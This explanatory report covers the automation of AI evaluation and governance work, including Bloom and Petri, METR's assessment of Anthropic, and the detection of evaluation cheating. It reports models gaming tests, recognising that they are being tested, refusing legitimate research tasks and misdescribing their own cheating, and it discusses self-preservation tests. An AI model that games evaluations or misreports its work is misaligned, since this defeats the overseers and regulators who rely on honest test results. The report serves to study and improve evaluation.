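Both of these views are about which whole field AI will take over first. A third view is that AI will take over part of each job and leave the rest to people. An evaluator's job includes running tests, which AI may soon do alone, and agreeing with a developer on what the results mean, which may need people for much longer. Alignment research divides in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI researchers have to cope with ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. In both governance and research, if AI speeds up only the quick, well-defined parts of a job, the other parts become the bottleneck.

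Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, gives the size of this effect. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a job takes 100 hours and AI can do 80 hours of it 20 times as fast, those 80 hours shrink to 4 and the other 20 stay the same. The job then takes 24 hours, which is about 4.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than 5 times as fast. The part that AI can't do grows from a fifth of the total time to five sixths.

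The overall speed-up depends heavily on p, the share of the work that AI speeds up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about designing computer hardware with AI, calculates that a 20-fold speed-up of only 20% of the work makes the whole job just 1.235 times as fast. The paper presents this as arithmetic, not a measurement, and notes that real workflows aren't serial: people can, for example, review one result while AI produces the next. AI may also learn to do some of the tasks first left to people, which raises p.

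*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same idea to people who direct AI agents. It treats a task as a long series of small decisions. The agent can't guess what the person wants for some of these decisions, so the person has to specify it. The person also has to divide up the work, check the output and correct mistakes. If each decision takes even a little human effort on average, a task with twice as many decisions takes twice as much human effort.

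Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task. Liang simulated tasks in which 30% of the decisions needed human instructions. A more accurate agent that caught most of its own mistakes reduced human effort by 57%, but the effort still doubled when the task did. Liang acknowledges that this follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. If an agent could learn what the person wants while it works, human effort might grow much more slowly than the task.

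The model also implies that human effort stays proportional to the task until the agent can handle all of it, including the checking, and then drops to almost nothing. Liang considers this sudden drop the prediction most likely to be wrong.

### Which legal duties AI can perform

The line between what AI can and can't automate is easier to see in compliance work, because a law specifies what a company must do. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier of the Institute for Law and AI sort these duties in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI to make much of compliance cheap.

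Many duties in proposed AI laws are computer work. AI can run evaluations, attack other models to find their weaknesses, and do much of the cybersecurity that protects models from theft. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to take over office work too, such as following changes in the law, turning them into company procedures, filing reports, training staff and writing to the regulator.

They also describe duties that resist automation:

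- **Physical work.** An AI agent that works only on computers can't guard a data centre.
- **Work that must involve a person.** In some forms of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws, the whole point is that people devise the attacks.
- **Fixed waiting periods.** A law might forbid a developer to distribute the weights of its best model (the numbers that make up the trained model) for six months. Better AI can't make six months pass any faster.

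Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, is more optimistic in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025). He went through the EU AI Act and concluded that AI can do part or all of the work for every compliance obligation in it. He expects costs to fall so low that people should treat most regulations as having no compliance burden. But he counts only the work of showing compliance, such as assessments and documentation, and leaves out the cost of changing a product to meet the rules. He also accepts that AI can't fully automate a duty to consult the public or to put a decision before a board. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger remaining costs than Ohm does.

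Neither paper measures how much time companies spend on each duty, so neither gives a value for p. When compliance is cheap, companies also send more documents to the regulator, who then has to judge them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's own AI could answer companies' questions almost instantly and analyse their comments on proposed rules. They think many governance tasks should remain exclusively human, but they don't list them.

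### Laws that wait for a tool

If AI will soon make compliance cheap, a legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only once a tool can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. O'Keefe and Frazier call a clause that sets this condition an automatability trigger.

Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain models without permission. It covers a model if its training compute cost more than $10 million and it substantially helps someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. Help is "substantial" if it raises the chance of success by 50%, or cuts the cost by 50%, compared with using the internet alone. Testing whether a model helps this much now depends heavily on human experts, whom large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

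The law would therefore take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which models the law covers. The system would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law and miss no more than 1% of those inside it. It would also have to summarise its analysis for human review and be available to every affected company for no more than $10,000 a model.

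All these figures are placeholders, but they show how much work would be left for people. Suppose companies put 10,000 models through the system and the law covers 100 of them. The system catches 99 of those and misses one. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99 models. People would then have to find out which half of the 198 flagged models are false alarms. The tests would cost up to $100 million, or up to about $1 million for each covered model the system finds.

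The number of false alarms depends on which models go into the system. If companies first exclude every model that cost less than $10 million to train, and 1,000 remain, the system wrongly flags only nine. The job then includes deciding how to count that cost and checking that companies counted it honestly.

The Secretary also has to establish that the error rates are low enough, which is itself a difficult technical governance task. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 1% of covered models, officials would have to test it on about 300 models already known to be covered, and it would have to catch every one. The example has only 100 covered models. Officials would also need another way to learn which models are covered, probably the slow expert studies that the trigger was supposed to spare companies. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves say that it would be hard to define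 and measure how much a tool reduces costs.

O'Keefe and Frazier raise two further problems. A malicious developer could use the system's verdicts as a training signal to teach a model to engineer pathogens. The trigger may also come too late to give the law force when it is most needed, if AI becomes dangerous before anyone can build a tool good enough to detect the danger. That order is plausible because the tool would have to test ability, and Hobbhahn considers such tests harder for AI to build. They conclude that the value of a trigger depends on whether policymakers are more worried about regulating too early or too late.

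A deadline would limit the delay. In 2025 the European Commission proposed something similar for many of the AI Act's high-risk systems, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support to comply, such as technical standards, and no later than 2 December 2027.

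### Whether cheaper oversight creates more of it

The amount of governance work, treated as fixed so far, may grow as the work gets cheaper. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's, under which people use extra computing power to do more work in the same time rather than finish the same work sooner. In the example above, a job that took people 100 hours now takes them 20. If clients order three times as many of these jobs, people work 60 hours for every 100 they used to. Their total hours exceed the original level only if clients order more than five times as many jobs.

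Steinhardt (2026), in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, gives a reason to expect demand to rise. He argues that rules often follow from technology, because measurement makes a problem visible and lets regulators hold somebody responsible for it, and because lower costs make good behaviour practical, as when cheap pasteurisation made safe milk the norm. He says AI governance lacks both, since METR often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations. If evaluations became cheap, developers would test their models more often for their own benefit, customers would expect it, and legislators could require it.

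Ohm's argument has a similar implication. Cheap compliance removes one of the main objections to new rules, and he warns that legislators might then write laws too complex for people to understand.

Steinhardt doesn't estimate how much demand would rise or how much of the extra work would go to people. He also has a stake in the argument, because he runs Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI, and recommends working there. But he offers historical examples, which others can check.

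### Methane leaks and fuel economy

One of Steinhardt's main examples is methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from oil and gas sites. Infrared imaging from space made it possible to trace a leak to a particular operator. He says this led the EU to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels, and that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection.

Methane measurement has improved. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* in which satellites detected leaks with 92% to 100% accuracy on clear days. AI already does part of the searching, as the UN information centre UNRIC describes in *AI helping UN detect methane emissions*.

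Repairs haven't kept up with alerts. A UN system has sent more than 5,000 alerts since 2023, but governments and companies respond to only 13% of them, according to UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). The alerts have contributed to a little over 40 verified repairs, or fewer than one per hundred alerts, though several alerts may concern the same leak. One repair in Algeria ended a decades-long leak, with a climate benefit comparable to taking half a million cars off the road. Still, the figures don't support the claim that fast repairs are normal.

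The response is somewhat better in the United States. Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit that tracks leaks, sent 460 notices to companies in 13 states in 2026, and about half replied. Its chief executive told Colman and colleagues that states differ in how they reward or punish companies, and that many lack staff. Satellites and AI have sped up detection enormously, so officials and operators now limit the speed of the whole process, which is the kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law describes. Market forces haven't solved the problem either, even though a company that repairs a leak has more gas to sell.

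Better measurement has not protected the rules either. In October 2026 President Trump announced that he was ending his predecessor's methane regulations, days after a satellite had found a large plume near the site of his speech. In November the European Parliament voted 341 to 224 for a two-year delay to the EU's methane monitoring duties for fuel importers, which were due to start in January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*, 2026). Importers had warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel while energy markets were strained.

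Fuel economy supports Steinhardt's argument better. A chassis dynamometer is a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, so a laboratory can repeat the same test on every car. Steinhardt credits it with making US fuel-economy standards possible. In this case, the measurement came with a required result and penalties for manufacturers that missed it. The standards also needed political support, and Congress passed them in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo had made fuel scarce.

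The comparison with car testing gives less reason to hope that cheap AI testing will create lasting work for people, because a laboratory can use much the same driving test year after year. AI evaluations need replacing sooner because models soon pass them, which leaves more design work for people or for AI. Cheating also creates work. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the laboratory test and cut their emissions only during it, and outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

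## How much evaluation engineering has in common with machine learning research

Machine learning research engineers, who build and run experiments on AI models, do most of what evaluators do. So automating AI research would also automate much of evaluation work. The table divides an evaluation of an AI agent into ten parts, using a test of whether a model can steal passwords as the example.

| Part | What the evaluator does | Does a research engineer do it too? |
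| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Work out who would steal passwords with AI and what harm would follow | Rarely |
| Task design | Choose break-ins that range from easy to very hard | Partly |
| Environment code | Build a simulated office network | Yes |
| Harness | Give the model a command line, a memory and a loop | Yes |
| Elicitation | Try other prompts, tools and training until the score stops rising | Yes |
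| Human baselines | Pay security experts to attempt the same break-ins | Rarely |
| Running | Run every task many times and restart the runs that crash | Yes |
| Statistics | Estimate how much the score would vary by chance | Yes |
| Log reading | Find out whether a run failed because of a bug, or succeeded by cheating | Yes |
| Write-up | Explain to a regulator what the score implies | Partly |

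The right-hand column is a rough judgement, but METR's recruiting supports it. In May 2024 it advertised for machine learning engineers and researchers to build tests of AI research ability, according to METR's *Updates*. In December 2023 it had offered a bounty for new tasks and asked separately for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations. A good programmer could write the implementations without being good at coming up with task ideas.

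The overlap also appears in descriptions of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (including the code and data), running them, and analysing the results. It adapts these stages from David Owen of the research group Epoch AI. One of its examples of a research idea is how an AI system might behave on a new evaluation.

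### How well AI writes evaluation code

Researchers at Amazon tested AI on several of the shared parts. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, describe EvalAgent, a system built on the coding assistant Claude Code. The user gives it an agent's source code and a request, which can be as vague as "evaluate this agent". EvalAgent then works in six stages:

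1. It plans what to measure and how to score it.
2. It writes test cases.
3. It adds a few lines to the agent's code to record what the agent does.
4. It runs the agent on the test cases and collects the records.
5. It writes and runs the scoring code.
6. It reports the results, the causes of any failures and possible improvements.

At each stage, EvalAgent loads instructions and templates prepared in advance, and it can look up current documentation for the software libraries it uses. This is pipeline automation, since people supplied the method.

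EvalAgent was tested on 20 agents, most of them small commercial-style programs such as a trip planner and a hotel search. Each agent came with one vague and one specific request, which made 40 evaluations. An evaluation counted as a success only if its code ran the first time and gave meaningful results, so a test that always produced zero would fail. EvalAgent succeeded on 26 of the 40 (65%) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 25 (62.5%) with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The agents' behaviour had been recorded beforehand, so these figures cover the planning and the scoring code rather than the whole pipeline.

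For comparison, they told the same coding assistant to make a plan and then implement it without the prepared instructions. It succeeded only 30% of the time with Sonnet and wrote 6.6 times as much code. It also tended to plan a careful judgement but then count keywords. One of its tests gave a trip planner the same score for "the museum was closed" as for a detailed plan of a visit.

Three experts compared the two systems' work and preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of their judgements, with another 10.5% tied. The other system was fairly easy to beat, since an AI judge preferred even a version of the assistant that skipped the planning. Another version, which read the agents' source code but not the records, succeeded 60% of the time with Sonnet, almost as often as EvalAgent. According to the paper, some of that version's evaluations ran on stand-in code rather than the agents' real behaviour.

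Up-to-date documentation made the biggest difference. Without it, EvalAgent's success rate with Sonnet fell from 65% to 20%, because libraries change after a model's training ends and the model then writes code for an old version. Even with it, Sonnet failed 14 times, and nine of those failures had the same cause, a function that one library expects by default. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a three-line fix would raise the success rate to 87.5%.

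These are ordinary programming problems, and AI companies have good reason to solve them for their own engineers. Sonnet 4.5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 65% figure is probably out of date. But the experiment didn't test any of the 20 agents for dangerous capabilities, and it involved no elicitation or human baselines. A separate problem is that a test may run but not measure the right thing. This also affects tools such as Bloom and Petri, which automate tests of how models tend to behave.

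AI already does some of the log reading. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Choosing the next experiment

Besides coding, elicitation requires an evaluator to change a prompt or a tool, look at the effect on the score and decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

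The study tested 20 models and 24 human experts. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. A model was twice as efficient as an expert if it took 20 hours to reach a score that the expert took 40 hours to reach.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023 without accelerating, so the recent jump is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

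Elicitation is the part of evaluation that most resembles these problems, because it also involves raising a score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something closer to task design, which has no score to raise, by hiding the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems. The model's efficiency relative to the experts, who could see their scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance.

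The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An evaluator who made the same mistake might report that a dangerous capability had increased when the difference was noise.

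None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the result doesn't show that people had better ideas. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that choice in *IdeaTaste* by giving models the research literature up to 2025 and comparing their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. This method penalises good ideas that nobody published that year, but the results suggest that models are weaker at choosing problems than at the experiments that follow.

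### The speed-up at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated whether these abilities were speeding up real research. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

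The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

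If the estimate is right, the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast, according to a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
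2. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

Suppose that AI also made evaluators ten times as fast at the parts they share with research engineers, and no faster at anything else. By Amdahl's law, they would finish an evaluation about 3.6 times as fast if the shared parts take up 80% of their hours, but only 1.8 times as fast if those parts take up half. The total speed-up therefore depends on how many hours evaluators spend on the work covered by each "yes" entry in the table above, and the number of such entries is a poor guide to it.

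Evaluators might still get more out of a given speed-up in labour than Anthropic's researchers do. In Cotra's calculation, most of a tenfold gain is lost because the computing power for experiments doesn't grow with it, but Wehner thinks labour is the main constraint on evaluations.

### Whether alignment research is moving at the same speed

METR's estimate covers work on making models more capable, so it doesn't measure how much AI has sped up alignment research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of that. It asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart.

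The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Most models did little better than chance, and with only 92 pairs, even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Comparing this with TasteVal doesn't show that AI is better at capabilities research than at alignment research. Jaffe and Sherburn scored models on the results of experiments, while Baig and colleagues scored them on agreement with experts about research nobody had done yet. Opus 5.5, the best model on TasteVal, also came out after TASTE. And AI has done well on alignment problems with a clear measure of success, as in Anthropic's experiment with training methods.

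The evidence suggests that AI's performance depends more on the type of task than on the field. In both evaluation and alignment, AI is good at running experiments that produce a score and less reliable at deciding which experiments are worth running. But nobody has tested the same models on matched tasks from the two fields, and EvalAgent's 65% can't be used as the evaluation result in such a comparison because it mostly reflects whether code ran.

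### Evaluation work that research engineers don't do

Human baselines are expensive and slow to arrange. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. AI can help find and schedule experts, but it can't replace them, because the aim is to learn what people can do. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design their experiments.

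Evaluators may need human baselines less as models overtake people, because comparing a model with an expert then reveals less. TasteVal already compares some new models with older ones and converts the result into human terms. But evaluators would still have to find harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

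Tests of biological or chemical knowledge also need specialists who can tell whether a model's instructions would work. If the instructions might work, the evaluators have to control who sees them, and a laboratory study requires permits and has to follow safety rules. AI may be harder to use for this work because models may refuse it. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, although all eight were AI research problems, and models seem even more likely to refuse to write test questions about pathogens.

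Evaluators also need access to information that the company controls. For the Anthropic assessment, METR and the company had to agree what METR could see, what Anthropic could redact and what METR could disclose about the redactions. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. AI could draft such a checklist in seconds, but the company would still have to decide whether to answer it.

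The Anthropic project combined both kinds of work. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. AI could therefore help analyze the data once people had negotiated access to it.

### Measures that could track the automation of governance work

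Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects human oversight. They want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research. Organisations that evaluate models could also use several of the measures.

| Measure | How an evaluation organisation could use it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' time | Log the hours spent on each part of an evaluation | Everyone has to use the same categories |
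| Trials with and without AI | Randomly allow or forbid AI on similar tasks and compare the results | Somebody has to judge the quality of the evaluations |
| Headcount | Compare the number of staff with the number of evaluations | Later evaluations may be much harder |
| Capital share of spending | Compare spending on computing with spending on people | Free tokens from AI companies don't appear in the budget |
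| AI use in important decisions | Record when AI helped decide that a model was safe | A person may sign without really deciding |
| Staff surveys | Ask how much faster AI makes the work | People are bad at estimating this |

Time logs look the most useful, because they would supply the number missing from the Amdahl calculation. They would need categories beyond the four research stages, since none of those obviously covers recruiting experts, negotiating access or explaining results to a regulator. If an alignment team kept the same logs, comparing the two sets would show in which field human hours were falling faster.

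Surveys are the easiest to run and probably the least reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that used a staff survey to argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

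## Whether automated evaluations measure what they claim to

AI can now write behavioural tests much faster than people, but the scores are useful to a regulator only if they reflect how a model really behaves. Two of the best-documented tools for automating such tests, Bloom and Petri, come from Anthropic's research programmes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) explains how the first tool works and how the researchers checked its results.

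### How Bloom and Petri work

A researcher gives Bloom a description of one behaviour, such as self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement), and can add some example transcripts. AI then carries out four stages:

1. An agent studies the description and works out how the behaviour might show up in practice.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the tested model's instructions and the tools available.
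3. It runs the scenarios, playing the user and making up the tools' replies as it goes. A run ends when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model showed the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues built tests of four behaviours this way in a few days and ran them on 16 models. People still chose the behaviours, and they had to read sample transcripts and adjust the settings until the scenarios matched what they had in mind, so the method is pipeline automation.

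Petri explores more widely than Bloom. An auditor model talks to the tested model in many kinds of scenario, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for many kinds of misbehaviour. A researcher might use Petri to discover that a model sometimes flatters users, then use Bloom to measure how often. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research.

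Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom less suitable for checking whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. This fits Hobbhahn's view of ability tests.

### What 40 transcripts can show

To check the judge, the Bloom team scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 AI models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked the transcripts identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. Agreement varied widely between judges. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

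With 40 transcripts, a 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. This is enough to show that Opus 4.1 was a much better judge than the weakest models, but not that it is reliable on any particular behaviour, because the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with just over three each. The 0.86 is also probably a little too high, because it is the best of 11 results and the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

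A rank correlation can also hide a consistent bias. If a judge scored every transcript two points higher than a person would, the order would stay the same, but a transcript that deserved a 5 would count as misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best on the low and high ones.

In their other check, they gave Claude hidden instructions to act in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects, and ran 50 conversations with and without each instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. It did not separate them for self-promotion, but that result was probably correct, because the team read the transcripts and found that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as much as the instructed version.

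Most of the planted behaviours were blatant, though. The instruction to defend objects raised the rate of that behaviour from almost zero to about 70%. A regulator may need to know whether a new model deceives users 2% of the time or 1%. In a set of 100 conversations, the size Gupta and colleagues used for their published tests, the difference would be about one conversation, which could easily be chance.

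The results also depend on which model runs the conversations. For one planted behaviour, becoming increasingly peppy, the gap between the two versions was about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and about six when other models did. In a test of whether models favour themselves, the ranking of the tested models also changed with the examiner's reasoning effort, although Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased in nearly every setting. Two companies that both report a Bloom score may therefore have run quite different tests, and Gupta and colleagues want everyone to publish the settings with the score.

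Bloom's own developers ran all these checks. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. AISI's use of Petri is a sign of trust, but it doesn't measure how accurate the scores are.

### When every judge agrees and the test is still wrong

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Even a perfect correlation with human scores wouldn't make it valid. Suppose a tester tells a chatbot that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself first, then asks whether it would, and the chatbot answers no. Every judge, human or AI, could give that answer the same good score without the test showing whether the chatbot would actually copy itself.

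Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, use a similar example to explain why that score may mean little. An agent in real use would find the news among many emails, chat messages and files. Nobody would point out the chance to escape or give it two answers to choose from, and it would have tools to act with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence on whether answers predict actions is still preliminary.

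Tests of ability can go wrong in the same way. In CVE-Bench, a hacking test, a model has to exploit a particular security flaw, for example to make a server stop responding. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-4o had overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the flaw. The automatic grader recorded a success because the server was down, and adding more judges who checked only whether it was down would not have caught the error.

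### What the logs reveal

Evaluators can catch this kind of error by reading the log, which records what the agent was told, what it did and how the grader scored it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score alone can mislead. The agent may have cheated, or the task may have been broken. An agent with real ability may still fail outside the test, or do something dangerous on the way to a correct answer.

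Researchers tested a method for finding flawed tasks on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles an airline's customers. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two AI judges then examined the logs, and the researchers checked each task themselves. They found flaws in half of the tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and another eight had database or grading errors. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

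The two averages imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the 25 flawed tasks, so removing them would nearly double the average even if they were just hard. The important finding is that people confirmed the tasks were broken. In a test of a dangerous capability, including broken tasks would make a model look much safer than it is.

The logs also showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules roughly four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two agents had similar scores. This comparison used only 13 tasks.

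Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections. One is that evaluators should build better tests instead. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Another is that if AI reads the logs, somebody has to check that AI, and so on without end. They reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right when a model floods a server, but less so when it draws a subtly wrong conclusion from an experiment. Some co-authors have a stake in the answer. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, makes the log-reading tool that the study used, and Hobbhahn's makes another.

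### Whether AI review finds errors that people missed

CAISI has the clearest numbers on cheating in evaluations. It used an AI to review logs from its earlier evaluations, and people then confirmed each successful case of cheating.

| Test | Tasks | What the AI reviewer found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 498 | o4-mini passed 5 tasks with fixes that wouldn't work in real use; o3 copied from newer code in 2 |
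| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | GPT-5 found answers online in 3 cases and o3 in 1 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 15 | Five models avoided the intended flaw on at least one task |

These cases had apparently escaped notice when CAISI first ran the tests. Someone who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 software transcripts at random would have had a 59% chance of missing all five bad fixes, whereas an AI reviewer can read every transcript.

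Making the reviewer reliable took a lot of human work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff started with reviewers that flagged far too much, then sorted the false alarms by hand and rewrote the criteria. They also combined the verdicts of several models. Showing the reviewers the intended solution to each task helped a great deal, but this is only possible for tasks that have one.

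AI review clearly helps evaluators cover more transcripts, but there is little evidence that it finds things a careful person reading the same transcripts would miss. Neither CAISI nor Kirgis and colleagues compared what people and AI found in the same logs. Kirgis and colleagues also learned after finishing that other researchers had already found many of the same faults in τ-Bench.

The need for review is growing. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that five leading models all sometimes broke the rules in its 2026 hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace reading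 the logs. AISI checked its AI monitor against cheating that people had already identified, but still treats the measured rates as minimums. Its staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, which slows the work.

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

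| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities.

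### Models that recognise a test

A test can also be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Evaluation awareness can distort tests of ability as well as safety. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public web-search test and obtained its answers.

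At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six models did worse in the tests. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they think they are being tested and so look too safe. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and a wrong explanation shifted them in the opposite direction from a correct one. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the test's purpose wrongly most often.

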